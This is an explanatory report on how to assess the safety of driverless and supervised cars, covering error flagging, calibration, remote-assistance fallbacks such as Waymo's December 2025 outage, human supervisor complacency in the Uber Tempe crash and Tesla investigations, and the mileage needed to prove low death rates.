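When false flags are counted, A does worse than B once 1.7% of its fallbacks fail. A's designers could cut unflagged errors to zero by flagging everything, but then the car would never drive. So a claim that a system flags 95% of its errors means little without the false-flag rate. The totals also leave out severity. If A's unflagged errors are more dangerous than B's, B may be safer even if A's fallbacks never fail.

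### How software can flag its own errors

Broken equipment is the easiest problem to detect, because a camera that delivers no image has obviously failed. Errors are harder to detect when the equipment is working, and engineers have several methods for finding them.

Most driverless cars compare sensors. If a camera and a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) each missed one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would miss one pedestrian in a million. Comparing them would flag nearly all the other misses. But heavy rain can degrade both sensors at once, which makes joint misses far more common than that. A comparison also checks only what the sensors measure. The camera and lidar can give the same position for every cone while the software misidentifies which lane the cones close.

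Another method uses the confidence score, typically between 0 and 1, that perception software attaches to each detection. A monitor can flag low scores, provided the scores mean something. They are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that 90% of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct:

probability of being correct, given confidence c = c

To measure how well a system's confidence scores match its accuracy, engineers sort its predictions into bins by score and find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. For example, if 1,000 detections have an average score of 0.99, the expected number of errors is 10. If the software made 50 errors, its accuracy was 95% and the gap is four percentage points.

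A well-calibrated system can still fail to flag its errors. A system that is right 99% of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate wrong answers from right ones. Calibration is also an average, so it can miss overconfidence in rare situations. The hypothetical car that wrongly passes one in ten stopped school buses could report 99.99% confidence everywhere, which would match its accuracy over all miles but be far too high near school buses.

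A system can use its scores to abstain, which means declining to decide when confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that it still decides, and risk is the error rate among those. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. Here are some points on the curve of an invented system that makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions:

| Coverage | Decisions accepted | Errors among them | Risk |
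|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 95% | 9,500 | 20 | 0.21% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 10 | 0.13% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 10 | 0.20% |

Abstaining on the least confident 5% of cases removes 80 errors, which is well worth the abstentions. The last ten errors have the highest confidence scores the system gives, so raising the threshold further discards only correct decisions and the error rate among the remaining decisions rises again. An assessor who sees only the first two rows might expect the error rate to keep falling.

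Abstaining is also harder for a car than for a diagnostic program, which can pass a difficult image to a doctor. A car moving at 30 mph has to do something in the next second, so it relies on the fallback every time it abstains.

Some monitors look for unfamiliar inputs instead. They compare what the car perceives with the software's training data, for instance by measuring how far the network's internal representation of a new image lies from those of the training images. This might flag a sofa on a freeway. The method fails when the network represents a strange object almost exactly as it represents a familiar one, and in that case the network is also likely to give the wrong answer with high confidence. The monitor may also miss familiar objects in an unusual arrangement, such as traffic cones set out in a new pattern, and it may falsely flag a new advertisement on the side of a bus.

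All these methods need a sign of trouble, whether a disagreement, a low score or an odd input. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied what happens when there is no such sign. They simulated a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. In 9,661 of 18,356 runs, they altered the information passing from the perception software to the control software, which treated the false version as genuine. Earlier simulations of this kind often started from the list of real objects and could only remove or distort them. This one could also add nonexistent objects.

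Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delayed information and errors in the direction of objects all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A sixth distortion, linear drift in perceived positions, reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not cause a statistically significant rise in collisions. The study covers a single simulated intersection, and the researchers chose which errors to insert, so it indicates how dangerous an error is once it gets through, but not how often errors get through on real roads.

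When information is delayed, the car reacts to where other vehicles were a moment ago, even if its sensors agree, its scores are high and the scene is familiar. A monitor that checks time stamps could catch that. A phantom object has no comparable sign of error, and one that stays in view, like the 19-second phantom that Kaul and colleagues found, also passes a check for consistency between successive images.

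Language models have the same weakness, and anyone can observe it. A model describes an invented court case as fluently as a real one. Its word probabilities reflect how likely the wording is, which is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. Asking the same question several times exposes answers that vary, but won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A developer can train the model to abstain, but the resulting risk-coverage curve has the same limit as the one above, because errors made with full confidence remain.

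### What counts as a safe fallback

Detecting a problem helps only if the system then responds correctly. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull over, so the car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

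Pulling over is usually safer than standing in traffic, but here it was more dangerous. A simple tally would still have recorded that the car detected a collision and responded as programmed. The car chose its fallback using the same perception that had just misjudged the crash. One remedy is to keep a car still after any collision with a person or an unidentified object until somebody has checked underneath it, although this would sometimes block a lane.

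A fallback ends in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, but they disagree about what qualifies. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard defining the levels of automation should set a minimum for it. He considers a car properly Level 4 if, while waiting for help, it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, he considers it arguably only Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

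That person would be a remote assistant, a staff member who responds to a driverless car's requests for help without steering it. (Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on letters from seven companies.) A remote assistant can recognise things that the software cannot, but a car that depends on a response needs a second fallback in case none comes. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its safety requirements call for the truck to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds. The letter describes how the truck is meant to behave but gives no test results.

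### When many cars need help at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and in some cases they also request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests caused a backlog.

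According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals were already out at noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals.

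The stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, not the number of different cars. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

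A queue can form quickly when many cars ask for help at once. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, as of February 2026. If each request took 30 seconds (an invented figure), they could answer 140 a minute, which is plenty when cars need help at different times. If 800 cars asked at the same moment, the assistants would answer 280 of them within two minutes, and the last car would wait almost six. Any of the other 2,200 cars that then needed help would have to wait behind them.

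The share of fallbacks that work therefore falls when a common cause makes many cars raise flags together, and testing one car at a time cannot reveal this. For a car already standing in an intersection, minutes in a queue for remote assistance matter much more than the delay in the connection, though discussions often concentrate on the delay. Senator Markey's office reports that Waymo's average one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff overseas. At 30 mph, a car covers a little over 3 metres in 250 milliseconds.

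Many of the requests were probably false flags, since the software already had a suitable rule for dark signals. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals don't have to contact remote staff. The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests. Telling the fleet about power cuts should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check. If a car misjudges crossing traffic at a dark signal, no one will have had a chance to stop it, so an assessor should want a new measurement of unflagged errors at dark signals.

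The change also addresses only one common cause. Koopman told reporters after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake might also cut the wireless connection, and then extra remote staff could not help. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026, when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

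### When the remote assistant is wrong

Remote assistance can also fail when only one car needs help and the reply is prompt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described such a case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a month after Waymo's school-bus recall, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.

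The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

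Until that reply, the system had done better than most of the human drivers around it. It had stopped, flagged its uncertainty and sent the assistant the right question. The assistant was the fallback, but the mistaken reply led the car to commit a violation. The reply also removed the car's uncertainty, so the error was unflagged from then on.

All the companies that replied to Senator Markey's office said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office argues in its report that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car needs its own evidence to reject advice, and it asks for advice when that evidence is weak. It can probably refuse a route that leads into a wall, because its sensors detect the wall. An answer about whether a bus has its signals on is harder to check, since the software asked because it could not tell. In Austin, the way ahead may also have looked physically clear.

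The report also raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated information. Either is possible, but the assistant was in Michigan, and a typical delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly explain why the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

Mistakes by remote staff limit how safe the system can be, however good its software is. Suppose a fleet meets 4,000 stopped school buses a week and refers about one in ten of them to remote assistants. If the assistants wrongly answer "No" in 1% of those cases, cars will illegally pass four buses a week even if the software never makes a mistake. An operator could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If their errors were independent, cars would illegally pass only one bus every 25 weeks. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because both assistants would be looking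 at the same pictures. Alternatively, the car could wait until its own sensors show that the bus has folded its stop arms or driven off, which takes longer but doesn't depend on anyone's answer.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor needs to know how often the system makes an error without flagging it, how often it flags an error when there is none, and how often the response to a flag succeeds, each measured in the situations where an error would be worst.

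The unflagged error rate is the hardest to measure because unflagged errors leave no entry in the system's log, so a company that reviews only flagged cases will never find them. It has to draw a random sample of the unflagged cases and have people, or slower and more thorough software, check them against the recordings. In 10,000 such cases from each system, a reviewer would expect to find about five errors by System A and ten by System B, too few to tell the two apart with much confidence. Records that the company does not control can also reveal unflagged errors. The bus in Austin had cameras that photograph vehicles that fail to stop, whether or not the vehicle's software detects anything unusual.

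System A flags 2% of its correct decisions, which is how often it interrupts a journey for nothing. But 68% of the flags it raises are false, and remote staff who see mostly false alarms all day may start to dismiss the real ones.

A response should count as successful only if the car reaches a safe place within a set time and doesn't block anyone who urgently needs to pass. In the power cut, more than 96% of Waymo's long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Counting all of those as successes would ignore that each stop lasted at least two minutes and that some cars blocked emergency crews. The assessor should also ask for tests in which hundreds of cars request help at once, the connection fails, or a remote assistant deliberately gives a wrong answer.

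Regulators already request some of the data needed to check whether a system flags its own errors. In one investigation, NHTSA asked when the system requested remote help in each incident, where that help was located, whether there was any delay, and whether the car detected an actual or potential collision. But assessors can't calculate a rate from incident records alone, because these leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often remote staff assist their cars. If a company won't give such figures to the assessor either, the cautious course is to judge its system on its total error rate, with no credit for flagging. System A's total error rate is ten times System B's, so System A's maker has a good reason to produce the evidence.

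## Testing whether a human supervisor catches the errors

A system that doesn't flag its own errors can still be safe if someone watches it and steps in when it goes wrong. Supervised driver assistance and road tests of unfinished driverless cars both depend on such a person. The assessor then has to measure how well the person watches as well as how well the software drives, because the errors that get through are those the software makes and the person misses.

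The share of errors that a human supervisor misses is harder to measure than to assume. It also changes when the software does, because people tend to watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants. Citing earlier experiments, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing changes on it. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but somebody still has to notice when it fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

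A driver has more to look at than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving. But the driver of a supervised car is waiting for the software to misjudge something, which may not happen for months.

Trust makes this worse, because people check an automated system less than the risk warrants when it usually works. This is called automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found it in both experts and novices when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not cure it. The review also covered automation bias, which leads people to overlook problems that an imperfect aid doesn't report and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Neither training nor instructions prevented that bias. If the same holds in cars, telling drivers to stay alert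 will achieve little.

Even a driver who is looking at the road may not react. In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

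A driver who does notice the error still needs time to act. Take-over time runs from a request or a sign of trouble until the person has control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over in non-emergency conditions. The median was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and about 6.1 for people who had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20. Those drivers were responding to a request, but an unflagged error comes without one, so the driver has to detect the problem before the take-over can begin.

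Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over manual control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. She argued that when failures develop within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, the plant should not be built.

### How a better system can be more dangerous

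Suppose a company releases three versions of a supervised system, each with a tenth as many dangerous errors as the last. Drivers watch each version less closely. These are invented figures:

| Version | One error per | Share missed | Errors caught per 10,000 miles | Errors missed per 10,000 miles | One gets through per |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 miles | 1% | 99 | 1 | 10,000 miles |
| 2 | 1,000 miles | 20% | 8 | 2 | 5,000 miles |
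| 3 | 10,000 miles | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20,000 miles |

Version 2 makes a tenth as many errors as Version 1, but its drivers miss 20% of them, compared with 1% for Version 1, so twice as many errors go uncaught. Version 2 would be safer than Version 1 only if its drivers missed fewer than 10% of its errors.

Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year corrects Version 1 about twice a week, which regularly reminds them to watch it. The same driver corrects Version 2 less than once a month. Version 2 is twice as dangerous, but a company that judged progress by how often drivers intervene would see a 92% improvement.

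The effect is temporary because the share of errors the driver misses cannot exceed 100%. Once the software makes only one error per 10,000 miles, it is at least as safe as Version 1 even if the driver is asleep. Between one error per 100 miles and one per 10,000, an improvement can do harm. The worst point depends on how fast attention falls, which will differ between drivers and systems. Training slides hosted by NASA contain a related argument that more automation of any kind brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The slides propose making the system's workings more visible so that the operator keeps track of the situation.

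Google ran into the problem in 2012, while developing a freeway system that a driver would have to supervise. It lent cars to employees from outside the project, who promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. Google reported in 2015 that one of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that another had fallen asleep. Google dropped the product and decided to build cars that need no supervision.

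The company never published how many errors these employees missed, and it had a commercial interest in presenting driverless cars as the better choice. But the employees had been warned, had agreed to the rules and knew they were on camera, so they had more reason to pay attention than most car owners do.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), using the car's data and a camera facing the operator, whose job was to supervise the software.

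| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
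| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control of the car to the operator | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

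The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software tracked the woman for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement and had to start predicting her path again.

Uber built in the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the car neither braked hard nor alerted the operator. Afterward, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car didn't brake hard even to reduce the severity of the impact. Uber was relying on the operator to act in these emergencies, but the software alerted her only a fifth of a second before impact.

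The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Police calculated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, so from 45 mph it needed about 22 metres to stop. An assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds 30 metres. To stop in time, an operator would have had to notice the danger about 2.6 seconds before impact. The woman appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see considerably better than the recording suggested.

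Phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television programme. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the data showed no interaction with it in the 19 minutes before the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the same road about 23 minutes before the crash. Nothing happened that time, and presumably nothing had happened on many earlier trips. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

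She had completed a three-week training course, had never been reprimanded and had received a performance award the previous quarter. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras would have shown how often she looked away, but the company rarely checked the recordings.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. One crash cannot establish how often operators miss errors, but the camera had recorded a useful warning sign before anyone was hurt. If an error had begun at a random moment while the car was moving, there was about a one in three chance that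 the operator would have been looking down.

### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla gives ordinary owners a similar task. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, as is the simpler Autopilot. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

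In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA had looked at frontal collisions with Autopilot in use. In 59 of the 109 with enough data, the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds, so those drivers probably had time to act but didn't. Tesla issued a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter attention checks. After further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate.

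Some errors leave even an attentive driver too little time to intervene, and NHTSA is investigating whether FSD makes such errors. It opened investigation PE25012 in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. Other Teslas moved into oncoming lanes, in some cases giving the driver little warning or chance to intervene.

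In at least some of the red-light cases, the car apparently stopped completely and then set off again. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to hover over the brake, and a car that pulls away at a moderate 2 metres per second squared travels 4 metres in its first two seconds. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

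By December 2025, the agency was investigating 62 complaints, according to Ott, and it gave Tesla until February 23, 2026, to answer its questions.

The other investigation, PE24031, concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla's cameras see poorly in these conditions, so a separate part of the software is supposed to detect the loss of vision and warn the driver. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 18, 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla has developed an update to the detection software, but estimated that it might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

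Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late for a person to correct it. A car that keeps steering smoothly into low sun while its cameras lose the vehicle ahead falsely reassures its driver in the same way.

NHTSA upgraded the visibility case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this means the agency has found enough to suggest that the problem may be real and significant. An engineering analysis usually precedes a recall, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and was the third investigation of FSD under way at once. In July 2026,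 the agency was still collecting evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) states that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone.

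None of these counts gives a miss rate. Drivers who catch an error in time may never report it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate inquiry into late crash reports, NHTSA (2025) sought to check whether any were still missing. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

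The counts can also include crashes the system did not cause. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported more deaths in cars whose records listed one of the systems as engaged, and noted how little the public can learn from redacted federal files. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Investigators need the pedal and steering data to tell whether a driver missed an error or caused the crash.

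### When assistance prevents crashes

Some driver assistance prevents crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, estimates that automatic emergency braking with a collision warning cuts rear-end crashes by about half. With this technology, the person drives and the machine monitors for mistakes, so boredom doesn't weaken the monitoring even if the machine has nothing to do for years.

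The car in Tempe had such a system, made by Volvo, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Without any action by the driver, its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but the result suggests that a simple automatic check can be more effective than a bored human supervisor.

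The evidence is weaker for systems that steer and control speed continuously while a person watches. Tesla publishes favourable crash rates for its own system, but they are hard to compare fairly with ordinary driving. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation reported little convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by emergency braking and similar features. Some cars with the automation did crash less, but part of the reduction was on slow roads where drivers were unlikely to be using it. Supervised systems may still help a tired driver stay in lane, but that benefit has to be weighed against the errors the driver stops looking for.

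Driver monitoring is meant to keep drivers attentive while they use the automation. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand, and a camera can track the driver's eyes and head. When IIHS followed 14 people using Autopilot over roughly 12,000 miles, the cars gave them almost 4,000 reminders to pay attention. The drivers learned to satisfy the reminders quickly, but spent more time on other activities in between. Keeping a hand on the wheel can become a habit that needs no attention, as filling in a log can for Bainbridge's operator.

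A camera is harder to fool without looking at the road. If one had set off an alarm after the Tempe operator had looked down for two seconds, it would have sounded four seconds before impact. She could still have stopped if she had begun to react within the next 1.4 seconds. After the crash, Uber introduced real-time monitoring and put a second operator back in the car. But a camera can't detect whether a driver who is watching a parked car expects the software to brake for it, and 21 people on Victor's test track hit something they were looking at. An assessor can give credit for monitoring that shortens long glances away from the road, but still needs to test whether drivers catch errors.

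### How to test a supervisor

The assessor can start by working out how good the driver would have to be:

highest tolerable share missed = tolerable rate of errors that get through ÷ error rate

If the requirement allows one uncorrected dangerous error per million miles, and the software makes one dangerous error per 100,000, drivers may miss at most 10% of them. A company that wants to rely on its drivers should show by experiment that they catch at least 90%.

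Real errors are too rare for such an experiment, so testers have to create some. In a simulator or on a closed track, the car drives normally until the driver has had time to relax. Then, without warning, it makes one of these errors, such as drifting towards the next lane or setting off at a red light. On the track, an engineer with separate controls can prevent a crash. Airports test their staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

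Each seeded failure needs a deadline, the last moment at which the driver could still prevent harm. If the car would cross into the oncoming lane after four seconds, and steering back takes one, the driver has three seconds to notice and begin to act. Acting any later counts as a miss. If 20 of 100 drivers miss the deadline, the estimated share is 20%, and the true figure is plausibly between about 13% and 29%. The system with a 10% limit would fail this test.

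Average take-over times are a poor measure of whether drivers take over in time. Drivers who all respond in about two seconds would meet a three-second deadline, but a group with the same average in which one driver in ten takes six seconds would miss it at least 10% of the time. The company should therefore report the full distribution of times, separately for each kind of error, because a slow drift leaves much more time to respond than a sudden turn.

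Testers also have to avoid keeping the drivers alert by accident. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A driver who meets five seeded failures in an hour will expect the sixth, so the miss rate will be lower than it would be on the road. The most informative result is each driver's response to the first failure, ideally after weeks of ordinary use. Such a test needs many drivers, since each provides only one good observation.

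Seeding failures belongs in tests, or in harmless exercises such as asking a driver to respond to a signal. Seeding them in customers' cars on public roads, to keep drivers watching, could cause the crashes it was meant to prevent. Bainbridge also thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

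The company can use data from cars already on the road to check whether the test was realistic. NHTSA's July 2026 request to Tesla includes several useful measures: the time from the first sign of poor visibility to the alert, from the alert to the system disengaging, and from the last alert to the crash, and the miles driven each month in each mode. These figures would show whether alerts arrive early enough and how often crashes occur. To calculate the share of errors that drivers miss, the company must also count the errors they caught and those they missed without consequence. Reviewers can find both by examining randomly chosen stretches of driving alongside video of the driver.

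The test has to be repeated after any large improvement in the software. Drivers who see a tenth as many errors will have less reason to watch, so a miss rate measured on the old version could make the new one look much safer than it is.

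## Calculating how much driving would prove a rare failure rate

A car with no supervisor has to be safe on its software alone. The most direct way to check is to let it drive and count its failures. This works well for common failures such as minor crashes. But deaths are much rarer, about one per 92 million miles on US roads in 2013, so a company can't drive far enough before release to measure their rate.

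### The zero-failure test

Suppose a car kills people at a rate of R deaths per mile, with the same small risk in every mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − R, so for n miles in a row:

chance of no deaths in n miles = (1 − R)ⁿ ≈ e^(−R × n)

If that chance is very small and nobody has died, the true rate is probably lower than R. At the usual 95% confidence, "very small" means 5% or less. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

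miles needed without a failure = −ln(0.05) ÷ R ≈ 3 ÷ R

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance.

The 95% means that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass only one time in 20. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safer than human drivers. A safer car can also fail. A car twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, giving it only a 22% chance of passing. A car ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time.

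A company can allow for a death by planning a longer test. For a car as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of at most one death in n miles is (1 + R × n) × e^(−R × n), which falls to 5% at about 435 million miles. Allowing two deaths takes 578 million. The company has to choose how many deaths to allow before the test begins. If it plans for none and extends the test to 435 million miles only after somebody dies, such a car's overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

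### RAND's mileage figures

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the 275-million-mile figure for RAND in *Driving to Safety* and converted the distance into time. A fleet of 100 test cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

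The same test is practical for less serious failures. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show that their rates are no higher, the 100 cars would together need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months, and 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take one month.

A record with no deaths shows only that the death rate is below some limit. Estimating the rate takes more driving, because the precision depends on how many deaths have occurred. If a fleet has had 96 deaths, chance could plausibly have moved that count by about 20% in either direction. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would be expected to drive 8.8 billion miles before having 96 deaths.

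Proving a modest improvement is harder still. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a car 20% safer would cause about 43 on average. The gap of 11 is just large enough to be statistically significant. But chance will push the car's count above 43 about half the time, and then the test will miss a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance that gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement:

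miles needed = L × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − L))²

H is the human death rate per mile and L is the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80%. The result is 11 billion miles.

The table adds the one-death test and a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, about Waymo's pace in March 2026.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | 100 test cars | 4 million miles a week |
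|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate below the human rate, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| The same, with one death | 435 million | 20 years | 25 months |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| A 20% improvement, with a 50% chance of detecting it | 5 billion | 225 years | 24 years |
| A 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 518 years | 55 years |

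Press accounts sometimes get these numbers wrong. Engineering.com's *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives 500 billion miles instead of 5 billion, a distance the 100 cars would need more than 20,000 years to drive.

Proving a smaller improvement takes far more driving, because the distance grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. By the same formula, proving a 10% improvement would take about 51 billion. Kalra and Groves imagined releasing cars early at the 10% level, but a regulator who made that the condition of release could not check it beforehand.

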